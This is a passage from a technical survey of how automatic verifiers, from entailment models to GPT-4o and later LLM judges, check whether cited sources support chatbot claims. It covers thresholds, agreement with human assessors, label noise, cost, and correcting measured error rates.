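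*RARR* uses windows of four sentences that never cross a heading. Goo and colleagues use windows of 600 characters and start a new one every 300, so a 1,500-character passage gives four windows. Because the windows overlap, any piece of evidence up to 300 characters long fits entirely inside at least one.

The verifier scores the claim against each window, and the software usually keeps the highest score. This makes sense when one passage contains all the evidence, since the rest of the page doesn't matter. It fails when the evidence is in two places. Suppose the council's annual report records the ban on page 2 and the £200 fine on page 9, and a verifier gives these invented scores:

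| Claim | Page 2 | Page 9 | Highest | Both pages joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council banned petrol leaf blowers in 2021 and set the fine at £200 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| The council banned petrol leaf blowers in 2021 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The fine is £200 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier rejects the full claim even though the report supports it. Splitting the claim works here because a separate page supports each half. It wouldn't help with the claim about the coup in Kinshasa, which needs both documents at once. Joining the texts, as ALCE does, would work for both claims but makes the input longer. *MiniCheck* takes the highest score across documents, and its developers acknowledge that their test data don't require evidence from widely separated places.

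Taking the highest score can also cause false acceptances, since every window is another chance for a mistake. If a verifier wrongly accepts 2% of windows, and its errors are independent, it has a 45% chance of accepting an unsupported claim on a page of 30 windows. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring windows share text. A contradiction elsewhere on the page has no effect on the score. If a newspaper article reports the ban in its opening paragraph and a correction at the bottom says the vote failed, the score still comes from the opening paragraph.

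Some evaluators read only the beginning of the source instead of using windows. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and its sources support nine of them. An accurate verifier that read everything would report that 10% are unsupported. If the evidence for four of the nine comes after the point where the verifier stops reading, it would report 50%, and the four extra failures would look the same as real ones. Goo and colleagues warn that truncating passages inflates the rate of unsupported citations severalfold.

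### Setting the threshold

Most verifiers accept a claim if its score is above 0.5. The exact threshold makes little difference for MiniCheck, because most of its scores are close to 0 or 1, but it can matter a great deal for other verifiers. A threshold of 0.5 has no special connection to what people would accept as supported.

Goo and colleagues choose the threshold from examples instead. They collect citations that people have judged unsupported, score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To catch a share 1 − α of unsupported citations, they set the threshold at the score in position

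*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where *n* is the number of examples. With 19 examples and a target of 90%, *k* is 18. If the 18th-lowest score is 0.42, the system flags every citation that scores 0.42 or less. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to take any of the 20 possible places in the ranking, and in 18 of them its score is at or below the threshold. The chance of catching it is therefore at least 90%, however bad the verifier is.

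If the verifier is bad, the system has to flag many good citations to meet the guarantee. The guarantee also holds only if new unsupported citations resemble the examples used to set the threshold. Goo and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter AttrScore model. They set the threshold using passages from the right paper that didn't contain the answer, which are fairly easy to reject. This threshold, 0.42, caught 90% of such cases, but only 37% of SciFact claims whose evidence was on topic and contradicted them. The threshold had to be 0.83 to catch 90% of those claims, and at that level the system would flag about 46% of the citations in real answers.

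### A changed number and a dropped qualifier

Suppose the council's annual report contains the sentence "Noise complaints in Lindmere's residential streets fell by 32% in 2022." One chatbot cites it for the claim that complaints in those streets fell by 23%. Another cites it for "Noise complaints in Lindmere fell by 32% in 2022", omitting "residential streets". The report supports neither claim, because the first gets the figure wrong and the second covers the whole town, including the town centre, where complaints could have risen. Each verifier's training gives some idea of whether it would catch these errors, but only a test could confirm it.

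The entailment model behind AutoAIS has a good chance of catching the wrong number, because it was trained on claims from VitaminC that differ from their source in one detail. The dropped qualifier is harder to catch, because leaving out a detail, such as the month of the leaf-blower ban, usually gives a claim that the source still entails. A model that has learned this pattern may therefore accept the claim about the whole town. Honovich and colleagues found that even their three best methods missed such fine distinctions. All three accepted a statement that "philately" is a French word, although the source described it as the English version of a French word.

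AttrScore's training included answers with a wrong name or number, so it might label the 23% claim "contradictory", which would give a developer more information than a plain rejection. But Yue and colleagues found that all their models performed poorly on contradictions, and even the best ones often labelled them "attributable". The claim about the whole town should be labelled "extrapolatory", but AttrScore could easily accept it. Many of its training examples for that label use a passage that lacks the answer entirely, while this source contains the right figure.

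MiniCheck's synthetic data mostly teach it to detect missing evidence, so it has to rely more on its training on Adversarial NLI to detect a wrong number. Checking every fact in a claim doesn't solve the problem of a missing qualifier either, because the claim contains the same facts as the source but applies them too widely.

An instructed model can write out 32% and 23% and compare them, and its prompt can warn against claims that are broader than the source. It can still accept numbers that don't match. In 2023, Yue and colleagues gave GPT-4 a claim that software engineers at Amazon earn $131,930 on average and a source that gave the figure as $132,147. GPT-4 accepted the claim because the numbers were "very close". Yue and colleagues traced 31% of GPT-4's errors to overlooked details such as numbers and dates, and another 14% to faulty comparisons like this one. Newer models should do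 better, but some cases have no clear answer. For example, people would disagree about whether the source supports a claim that complaints fell by "about a third". Rounding accounts for 10% of the ambiguous cases that Seo and colleagues found in existing test data. An instruction can state how much rounding to allow, whereas a trained verifier's tolerance depends on the examples it learned from.

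### Groundedness and faithfulness scores

Software for building and testing chatbots often reports a score for "groundedness" or "faithfulness" instead of attribution. In RAGAS, an open-source toolkit, a language model splits the answer into statements and checks whether it can infer each one from the retrieved text. The faithfulness score is the share of statements that pass.

The faithfulness check uses every document the search returned, whether or not the answer cites it. Suppose a search returns a council's minutes and a bus timetable, and the chatbot reports a ban recorded in the minutes but cites the timetable. The statement's faithfulness score is 100% because the minutes support it, but its citation recall is 0. The faithfulness score can therefore show that the retrieved documents support an answer even when a reader couldn't confirm it from the citations.

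A developer can use the same software to check citations by giving it only the cited source for each statement. Goo and colleagues used RAGAS this way as one of the verifiers they compared. OpenScholar, a system that answers questions from scientific papers, includes its own check of whether each citation supports its sentence. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* also checks statements against their cited sources but calls the result faithfulness, so readers can't tell from a score's name which text the software used.

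### Cost and speed

A thorough check needs many judgements. The short biographies in FActScore contain 26 to 41 facts each, and checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 judgements. The developers of *MiniCheck* calculated what it cost in 2024 to judge 13,000 claims:

| Verifier | Cost |
|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | $0.24 |
| Entailment model, 11 billion parameters | $7.39 |
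| GPT-3.5 | $4.75 |
| GPT-4 | $107 |
| GPT-4, after splitting each claim into facts | $212 |

At these average prices, checking one biography would cost between about $1.10 and $1.70 with GPT-4, and less than half a cent with MiniCheck. Splitting claims doubled the cost of using GPT-4 and hardly changed its accuracy. Human judgements cost far more, at about $1 for each answer and source in Liu, Zhang and Liang's study of search engines. GPT-4 and its price are long out of date, but the ratio between its price and MiniCheck's explains why researchers kept building small verifiers.

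Judging several sentences together is cheaper if they share a source. Assessing whole summaries at once, rather than sentence by sentence, cut the cost of using GPT-4 on two sets of dialogue summaries from $16.70 to $6.72, with almost the same accuracy. The savings are small when an answer cites a different page for every sentence, because the model still has to process every page.

In 2025, Seo and colleagues still considered large models impractical as verifiers for training other models, which may require scoring a huge number of outputs. A model that writes out its reasoning also has to generate that text before giving a verdict, while an entailment model needs to produce only a "1" or a "0". Goo and colleagues chose the 3-billion-parameter AttrScore model in 2026 because it separated supported from unsupported claims about as well as GPT-4o and ran on their own hardware. Their published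 software runs on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory or on an ordinary processor, and repeats their full set of checks in about two hours.

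## How closely automatic verifiers agree with people

A verifier can rank systems in nearly the same order as people do and still be wrong about many single claims. The verifier with invented counts in the table of 100 claims accepts 90% of supported claims and 40% of unsupported ones. If a system's true share of supported claims is *p*, this verifier reports

0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.5*p*

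The verifier gives a score of 60% to a system with 40% of its claims actually supported, and 80% to a system with 80% supported. Its scores correlate perfectly with the true shares across systems, even though its kappa on individual claims is only 0.5. However, the differences between the systems' scores are half their true size, and the perfect correlation depends on the verifier having the same error rates on every system's answers.

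### Whole systems and single claims

Bohnet and colleagues compared AutoAIS with human ratings of systems that answer a question and cite one Wikipedia paragraph. Five people rated each system's answers to 1,000 questions, and the majority rating was used. Across systems, AutoAIS scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the human AIS scores, compared with 0.45 for exact match with a reference answer, a common way to grade such systems. On single questions, the correlation for AutoAIS was much lower and more variable, so Bohnet and colleagues advise against relying heavily on the score of one answer.

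An automatic score that correlates highly with human ratings can still misstate the size of the difference between two systems. Two of the systems took their answers from the same language model and differed only in how they found a paragraph to cite. One used the top result of a keyword search, and the other chose from 50 results of a neural search, which compares meanings instead of words. The second system scored about ten points higher than the first on AutoAIS (50.1 against 39.9), but only five points higher in human ratings (51.9 against 46.9).

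Bohnet and colleagues also used AutoAIS inside a system to choose which of 50 retrieved passages to cite. Human ratings rose from 65.5 to 71.4 for the best system that searches before answering, and from 55.6 to 59.0 for the best one that searches afterwards. But people rated both versions lower than expected from their AutoAIS scores and the trend across the other systems. Choosing the highest of 50 scores favours passages that the verifier overrates, so its errors no longer cancel out. Anyone who uses a verifier this way needs a different judge to measure the result.

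In *RARR*, Gao and colleagues used the same entailment model to score sentences against evidence from the web. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.74 across 450 cases, though the model tended to accept unsupported sentences.

AutoAIS could be much higher than people's scores. Text from PaLM, a Google language model, had an AutoAIS score of 45.6 before any editing, but people gave it 35.4. When another Google model, LaMDA, supplied the evidence for the same text, AutoAIS was 39.5 and people's score was 18.3. In Bohnet and colleagues' study, the entailment model scored some systems that used keyword search up to seven points too low, so no fixed correction would work for both studies. Part of the difference may arise because the studies calculated AutoAIS differently, since even sentences that the model would reject add something to *RARR*'s average.

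### The details that verifiers miss

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) compares verifiers on single claims, using seven pooled datasets in which people had judged whether evidence supports a claim. The claims include answers from commercial search engines, answers to specialists' questions about their own fields, and chatbot replies. Half of the claims are supported, so guessing would score about 50%.

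Li and colleagues measure performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. A label's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (what share of the verifier's uses of the label are correct) and recall (what share of the claims that should get the label do get it).

After training on 13,322 of these examples, GPT-3.5 scored 77.7% on new claims from the four datasets it had trained on and 81.9% on claims from the other three. A 3-billion-parameter AttrScore model trained on the same examples scored 77.7% and 84.2%, so small size was not the main obstacle. No model reached 62% on the specialists' questions.

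GPT-4, which had no extra training, erred mostly by accepting unsupported claims. The published error rates imply that it accepted 66% of the unsupported claims from search engines and rejected only 7% of the supported ones. When it had to write out its reasoning first, it accepted 39% and rejected 17%. Stricter prompts had a similar effect on GPT-3.5, which accepted fewer unsupported claims but rejected more supported ones, with little gain overall. Adding the user's question to the prompt didn't help either. GPT-3.5 then rejected some well-supported claims because the evidence didn't quite answer the question.

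Li and colleagues examined 321 of GPT-3.5's mistakes. In 66% of them, it had missed or misread a detail or failed to draw a simple inference. In one case, it treated the claim that a man was once an important member of the Party "but became a traitor" as equivalent to evidence that he was apparently a Party leader who fell out of favour with the regime. Among the false acceptances of this kind, 43% came from skipping a detail in the claim and 41% from inferring too much. Among the false rejections, 46% came from overlooking or misreading details in the evidence and 39% from inferring too little.

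Another 27% of the mistakes arose because annotators saw whole web pages, while the model received only the useful parts they had copied out. A human label can therefore depend on text that the model was not given.

One of the labels that Li and colleagues call mistaken is probably correct. The claim is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. The extract discusses a possible appearance in 2026 and places Ireland's last finals "24 years earlier", which is 2002. The annotators accepted the claim, but GPT-3.5 rejected it, probably because it failed to do the subtraction. Li and colleagues side with GPT-3.5 because they think nobody could infer the claim from the extract.

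### Newer models and cleaner labels

In 2023, Yue and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 85% for GPT-4 on citations from Microsoft's New Bing. They warned against too much optimism because New Bing itself ran on GPT-4, and a model may be poor at detecting the kinds of errors it makes.

Later scores are higher partly because the models improved and partly because researchers corrected the labels. Seo and colleagues drew 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including two that are also in *AttributionBench*, with about equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. To find faulty labels, they had four language models judge every example, then used further language-model checks to screen the reasoning wherever a verdict contradicted the label. People reviewed the 344 examples that remained and found that the model was wrong in 68, the label was wrong in 117, and the other 159 were ambiguous.

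The table gives macro-F1 before and after Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 were leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI when the study appeared in 2025.

| Verifier | Original labels | Cleaned labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 |

MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among the nine verifiers in this comparison. o1 ranked first, with nine worked examples in its prompt.

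If the labels of the ambiguous examples (9.1% of the total) were no better than a coin toss, even a flawless verifier would have scored only about 89% on the original labels. It would have been marked wrong on half of those examples and on the 6.7% with a wrong label. The labels may therefore account for nearly half of the gap between Claude's 76% and a perfect score.

The cleaned scores are probably a little too high. People reviewed only examples where a model's answer differed from the label, so wrong labels that matched all four models' answers stayed in the test. This selection also explains why o1 scored only 9.4% on the ambiguous examples, far below guessing. An example could enter that set only if a strong model's answer had differed from its label, and other strong models' answers were then likely to differ from it too.

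### GPT-4o against trained assessors

Thakur and colleagues made a much larger comparison, using 45 submissions on 36 topics from the 2024 TREC track. NIST's trained assessors and GPT-4o each graded whether the first citation of a sentence gives it full, partial or no support. The assessors graded 22 of the topics from scratch, while for the other 14 they saw GPT-4o's grade and could change it.

| | People, from scratch | GPT-4o, same pairs | People, shown GPT-4o's grade | GPT-4o, same pairs |
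|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2,752 | 3,110 | 1,812 | 2,045 |
| Partial support | 1,652 | 2,421 | 1,076 | 1,330 |
| No support | 2,338 | 1,211 | 1,277 | 790 |
| Total | 6,742 | 6,742 | 4,165 | 4,165 |

When people graded from scratch, they and GPT-4o gave the same grade to 56% of the pairs. Based on the counts, they would have agreed on 34% by chance, so kappa is about 0.33.

GPT-4o was more lenient than people, marking about half as many pairs as unsupported. It found at least partial support in 60% of the pairs where people found none. When GPT-4o found no support, people agreed 76% of the time.

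Agreement rose to 72%, and kappa to about 0.57, when people could see the model's grade. The topics were different, but GPT-4o's grades had much the same distribution in both groups, so the topics probably don't explain the rise. Seeing the grade may have helped some assessors notice evidence they would otherwise have missed, and others may have gone along with a grade that looked reasonable. Either way, the 72% doesn't measure agreement between independent judges.

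The rankings of the submissions matched much better. Thakur and colleagues compared them using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that both judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was above 0.79 for both weighted precision and weighted recall in both groups. At 0.79, the judges disagree about the order of roughly one pair in ten. The scores themselves differed more. When people graded from scratch, their average grade with TREC's weights was 0.53, compared with 0.64 from GPT-4o.

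A tau of 0.79 can't be compared directly with Bohnet and colleagues' correlation of 0.96, which is a Pearson coefficient and measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. The two measures can differ widely on the same data. For single sentences, Xu and colleagues found that CiteEval-Auto's ratings correlate with people's at 0.73 by Pearson's measure and 0.49 by Kendall's.

For the 2025 track, Upadhyay and colleagues used GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to judge support automatically, again alongside NIST's assessors. They also compared a group of language models with the assessors on whether retrieved passages were relevant to what the user asked. As in earlier comparisons, the models closely reproduced the assessors' ranking of whole systems, but their scores for single queries matched the assessors' much less closely.

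### A second look at the disputed pairs

Thakur and colleagues checked whether people or GPT-4o were right when the two disagreed. They randomly selected about 15 disputed pairs from each topic, 537 in all, and had another person judge them from scratch.

| | Same grade as GPT-4o | Same grade as the assessor | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors worked from scratch | 51% | 31% | 0.29 | −0.03 |
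| Assessors saw GPT-4o's grade | 52% | 37% | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The way the pairs were selected makes a low kappa almost inevitable, so the value of −0.03 is weak evidence that two trained people agree no better than chance. The sample leaves out every pair on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed, and those are mostly the easy ones. In the remaining pairs, agreeing with one judge means disagreeing with the other, so the two rates of agreement cannot add up to more than 100%.

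Among the disputed pairs, the new judge matched GPT-4o more often than it matched the assessor, by 20 points. Over all the pairs, the gap is only about nine points, because 44% of them were in dispute. For example, suppose the new judge would have confirmed 90% of the grades on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed when the assessor graded from scratch. It would then match GPT-4o on about 73% of all pairs and the assessor on about 64%. The 90% is an assumption, but the nine-point gap doesn't depend on it.

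Thakur and colleagues take the result as a sign that language models can be a reliable alternative to human assessors. One extra judge is weak evidence for that. This judge found full support in half of the disputed pairs, while the assessors had found no support in 47% of them. A lenient person will agree more with a lenient model, regardless of which judgments are correct. The researchers also ran Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on the disputes. For the pairs that people had graded from scratch, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. Two models that make the same mistakes can agree this well, so agreement from a second model is weaker evidence than agreement from a second person.

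Some of the assessors' errors are obvious. One sentence states that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gives both ages, but the assessor found no support, probably after reading too quickly. In another case, the assessor judged a sentence about Swift's relationship with Harry Styles to be fully supported by a passage that doesn't mention him. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes rely on what they already know.

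GPT-4o made different mistakes. It confused related terms, such as police and security specialists. It sometimes ignored the end of a sentence and rated the rest as fully supported. It also tended to rate a sentence as partially supported when the passage shared its theme but none of its content.

### Similar scores, different errors

Later models are good at noticing wrong details, at least when someone has planted them. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from 2025 and 2026 on 624 pairs of a claim and its citation, all from one long report on 25 topics. The researchers had altered about 60% of the report's claims, for example by changing a date, swapping cause and effect, or linking to an unrelated page. One altered claim defines a Taylor series as a finite sum but cites a calculus textbook that defines it as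 an infinite one. The models rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest alterations and nearly all of those that stated the opposite of the truth.

The models were worse at recognising citations that do support their claims. F1 for the label "supported" ranged from 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.72) for GPT-OSS-120B, the cheapest model, to 0.75 (0.68 to 0.82) for Claude Opus 4.6, which cost about 49 times as much per judgement. All eight models' intervals overlap, and Leung and colleagues conclude that the models are statistically indistinguishable on this task. That may be too cautious, because every model judged the same pairs, and a pair-by-pair comparison could reveal a difference that separate intervals don't show.

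Models with similar F1 scores can make opposite errors. The published scores and error rates for two of the models imply the following counts.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of 115 supported citations | 94 | 61 |
| Accepted, of 509 unsupported citations | 71 | 12 |
| All accepted citations | 165 (26%) | 73 (12%) |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The true share of supported citations is 18%, so one model would make the report look better than it is and the other worse. Their F1 scores are close only because supported citations are rare in this test. If 80% of the citations were supported and the error rates stayed the same, GPT-5.4-mini would have an F1 of 0.88 and GPT-OSS-120B an F1 of 0.69.

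The 18% is surprisingly low. Leung and colleagues left about 40% of the claims unchanged, so more than half of these seem to have failed too. Either the report's citations were poor to begin with or the gold labels are strict.

Six language models also helped to make those labels. They judged every pair, and a person then reviewed their verdicts and settled their disagreements. Two of the six, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini, were also among the eight models under test, which may have raised their scores. On the disputed pairs, where the reviewer's own judgement mattered most, Claude's F1 fell to 0.67, while GPT-5.4-mini, which had no part in the labels, rose to 0.78 and ranked first. Like the TREC assessors who could see GPT-4o's grades, the reviewer saw the models' verdicts, which may have biased the labels towards the models.

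### Why partial support is the hardest grade

At TREC, people grading from scratch agreed with 76% of GPT-4o's "no support" grades and 66% of its "full support" grades, but only 33% of its "partial support" grades.

Older verifiers have the same difficulty. Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text*, tested several on 12,681 citations that people had graded for Liu, Zhang and Liang's study of search engines. The table shows how well two of them separate each pair of grades, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. BERTScore only measures how similar two texts are in meaning.

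| Grades to separate | AutoAIS | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Full and none | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Full and partial | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Partial and none | 0.74 | 0.79 |

An entailment model is trained to answer yes or no. A source that supports only half of a claim doesn't entail it, so the model can give it the same score as an unrelated source. Zhang and colleagues give the example "Love leads to growth while being in love is about ownership". The cited page supports the part about growth, and people graded it as partial support, but AutoAIS gave it 0.0004. BERTScore handles partial support better because a partial match still makes two texts more similar. However, a page on the right topic also scores as similar when it doesn't address the claim.

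Missing context can also lead a verifier to give a fully supported claim a low score. In one example, the claim is that some people think sport should allow performance-enhancing drugs. The cited passage argues that young athletes should be allowed "the same drugs", without naming them. People graded this as full support, but AutoAIS gave it 0.055. Zhang and colleagues had cut the pages into pieces of at most 150 words, so the explanation of which drugs were meant may have been in another piece.

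People don't apply the middle grade, partial support, consistently either. They gave it to 11% of the citations in Liu, Zhang and Liang's data and to 25% at TREC. The systems and questions differed, and so did the definitions of the grades. Liu, Zhang and Liang's "no support" includes sources that contradict the claim, while TREC's written definition covers only passages that are "completely irrelevant". One sentence graded at TREC says Taylor Swift became less naive and more discerning in relationships as she matured. The cited passage quotes someone who calls her "way less naive" now. The assessor graded this as no support and GPT-4o graded it as partial support. By the written definition, GPT-4o seems to be right.

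### How far human disagreement limits a verifier

No verifier can agree perfectly with inconsistent labels, but the size of the effect depends on how many raters judged each claim. Suppose every rater answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent. Two raters will agree with each other on 68% of the claims. A verifier that makes no errors will agree with a single rater on 80% of the claims and with the majority of five raters on 94%.

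A verifier can therefore match the majority more often than a typical rater does, so the rate at which two people agree is not an upper limit on its performance. The studies are also hard to compare because they collected human judgments differently. Bohnet and colleagues used the majority of five raters, whereas Gao and colleagues, after a pilot phase, had one person rate each *RARR* example. Mistakes by individual raters may be part of the reason *RARR*'s correlation was 0.74 rather than 1.

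Real disagreements are not always independent errors, though. Even the trained AIS annotators reached an alpha of only 0.69 to 0.79. When Seo and colleagues reviewed their 344 suspect examples, spending about four minutes on each, the two annotators' first answers agreed on 52.4%. These were unusually hard cases, and a second round settled some of them. Of those that stayed ambiguous, 38% had a source that was incomplete or only hinted at the answer, 30% had wording that could be read in more than one way, and 20% required outside knowledge.

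In one example, a football article refers to "United" and the claim refers to the "Red Devils", Manchester United's nickname. As with the golfer's green jackets, adding raters doesn't settle whether the article supports the claim. If two panels reach opposite majorities, a verifier can agree with only one of them.

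## Why the same text can get very different scores

Two verifiers that did well in tests can report very different rates of unsupported citations for the same answers. To measure the effect, Goo and colleagues collected answers from four open models in the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families to questions that require several scientific papers. The models answered first alone and then inside OpenScholar and PaperQA2, two systems for reviewing scientific literature. The researchers kept the retrieved passages fixed, so the answers differed only in how the models wrote and cited.

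They also tested five verifiers on 208 claim-passage pairs from SciFact. The passage supports the claim in 137 pairs and refutes it in the other 71.

| Verifier | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore, 3 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| OpenScholar's own citation check | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model | 0.25 | 0.97 |

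Stricter verifiers flagged more of the citations in the generated answers as unsupported. The rate ranged from about 3% with AttrScore, for models working alone, to between 14% and 18% with DeBERTa-NLI. Every verifier flagged a few percentage points more in answers from the two review systems, so part of the range reflects differences between the answers. For any one set of answers, the highest rate was three to six times the lowest.

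Newer judges can differ just as much. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a test of chatbots that coach people on dental hygiene, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged hallucinations in 39% of one chatbot's replies, while Granite-4.2-30B flagged them in no more than 7% of the same replies. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 behaved very differently under one prompt and more alike under another, so some of the disagreement comes from how each model interprets a vague instruction. Both tests suggest that stronger models alone won't remove the problem, though neither was about citations.

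### Agreement on what to accept and what to flag

Goo and colleagues compared three of the verifiers on 300 cited sentences. The counts for AttrScore and DeBERTa-NLI follow from the percentages they published.

| | DeBERTa-NLI accepts | DeBERTa-NLI flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore accepts | 243 | 44 | 287 |
| AttrScore flags | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Total | 247 | 53 | 300 |

The two verifiers gave the same verdict on 252 sentences, or 84%, but their kappa is only 0.22. Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when nearly all the verdicts are the same, an effect that *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls a paradox. Goo and colleagues therefore also calculated agreement separately for each verdict. This class-specific agreement is twice the number of sentences on which both verifiers gave the verdict, divided by the total number of times either of them gave it:

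agreement on accepting = 2 × 243 / (287 + 247) = 0.91

agreement on flagging = 2 × 9 / (13 + 53) = 0.27

Across the three pairs of verifiers, agreement was 0.90 to 0.96 on which citations to accept but 0.27 to 0.30 on which to flag. Goo and colleagues conclude that no single set of flagged citations can be trusted.

Much of the agreement in the high figures could be due to chance. If the 287 sentences AttrScore accepted and the 247 DeBERTa-NLI accepted had been chosen at random, their agreement on accepting would still have been almost 0.89.

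The low figures have more than one cause. AttrScore flagged only 13 sentences, so its agreement with DeBERTa-NLI on flagging could not have exceeded 0.39. DeBERTa-NLI also flagged nine of those 13, which suggests that it mostly applies a stricter version of the same standard. AttrScore and GPT-4o differ in which citations they rate worst, so moving a threshold wouldn't fix their low agreement. They flagged 13 and 20 sentences but only five in common, giving an agreement of 0.30 when 0.79 was possible. With so few flagged sentences, though, the 95% confidence interval for that agreement runs from 0.08 to 0.50.

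A larger sample shows the first pattern again. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, checked 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, which writes answers from Reddit users' comments. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, and GPT-4o-mini flagged 11.0%. Both flagged 8.7%, so MiniCheck rejected about four-fifths of the claims GPT-4o-mini rejected, plus another 20.1% of the sample that GPT-4o-mini accepted. Goyal and colleagues treat the 8.7% as a conservative signal of unsupported claims, but the true share could be lower because two verifiers can make the same mistake.

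Rankings sometimes stay the same when the verifier changes. Finance had the highest rate of the four subject areas on Reddit with both verifiers, at 37.5% and 13.5%. But in *ASSERT* (2026), which covers audits of AI systems' behaviour rather than their citations, three judges scored the same conversations and did not all rank the three systems in the same order.

Choosing equally accurate verifiers doesn't solve the problem either. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo with the same MiniCheck model on 14 datasets. The two models had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), at 76.2% and 77.4%. Yet on five of the datasets, the two models agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged.

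### What the error rates predict

Let *p* be the true share of citations that are unsupported. A verifier flags the unsupported citations that it correctly rejects and the supported ones that it wrongly rejects, so the measured rate is

flagged share = *p* × specificity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − sensitivity)

This calculation uses error rates from the SciFact results of Goo and colleagues, who don't do the calculation themselves. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 citations are unsupported.

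| | AttrScore | DeBERTa-NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among 500 unsupported citations | 270 | 485 |
| Flags among 9,500 supported citations | 950 | 7,125 |
| Flagged share | 12% | 76% |

Most of the flags are false alarms with either verifier, because there are 19 times as many supported citations to make mistakes on.

The rates on real answers were far lower. AttrScore flagged 4.3% of the 300 sentences, and DeBERTa-NLI flagged 17.7%. No value of *p* can explain these figures, because at their SciFact error rates the verifiers would flag 10% and 75% even if every citation were good. AttrScore's mismatch could be partly chance, since its sensitivity was 0.94 on another 802 SciFact pairs, but chance can't explain DeBERTa-NLI's. DeBERTa-NLI must have either accepted at least 82% of the supported citations in these answers or flagged very few of the unsupported ones, and neither fits its results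 on SciFact.

The wording of the claims is a likely reason. SciFact's claims share few words with their evidence, while a model that writes from a passage tends to reuse the passage's wording. Godbole and Jia found that verifiers wrongly reject supported claims more often when the claims share few word pairs with the source. SciFact's unsupported claims are also unusual because the evidence contradicts them, whereas many bad citations lead to a page that doesn't address the claim.

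This weakens Goo and colleagues' explanation of the 14% to 18%. They attribute most of the rise to strict verifiers rejecting good citations, and point to DeBERTa-NLI's sensitivity of 0.25. False rejections may well be the main cause, but the SciFact figure doesn't measure how many there were. Nobody labelled the citations in the generated answers, so the true rate is unknown.

Godbole and Jia show that one verifier's error rates can vary widely between datasets. Across their 14 datasets, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model had a sensitivity between 53% and 94% and a specificity between 31% and 91%. For Bing Chat's answers in one dataset, a smaller MiniCheck model labeled 13.1% of claims as unsupported, close to the 9.4% that people found. In a dataset of specialists' questions, it labeled 57.1% of Bing Chat's claims as unsupported, while people found 16.7%.

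### Correcting a measured rate

An evaluator who knows the verifier's error rates on the text in question can work backwards from the flagged share. Rearranging the formula gives

*p* = (flagged share − (1 − sensitivity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a verifier passes 90% of supported citations (a sensitivity of 0.9) and flags 60% of unsupported ones (a specificity of 0.6). If it flags 30% of an answer's citations, the estimated share of unsupported citations is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 40%. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, proposed in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges.

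With the SciFact error rates, the formula turns AttrScore's 4.3% into −13% and DeBERTa-NLI's 17.7% into about −260%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026) that a result below 0% or above 100% means the error rates are incompatible with the measured share. A result within that range doesn't prove that the error rates are right.

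The correction becomes unstable as the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 1. At exactly 1, the verifier flags supported and unsupported citations equally often, so its flagged share contains no information about *p* and the formula divides by zero. Just above 1, the small denominator magnifies every error. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of two points in the estimate of *p* when the denominator is 0.5, and ten when it is 0.1.

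Uncertainty about the error rates matters as well, especially when few citations are unsupported. Suppose a verifier with a specificity of 0.6 flags 12% of citations:

| Sensitivity | Estimated unsupported share |
|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0% |
| 0.90 | 4% |
| 0.92 | 8% |

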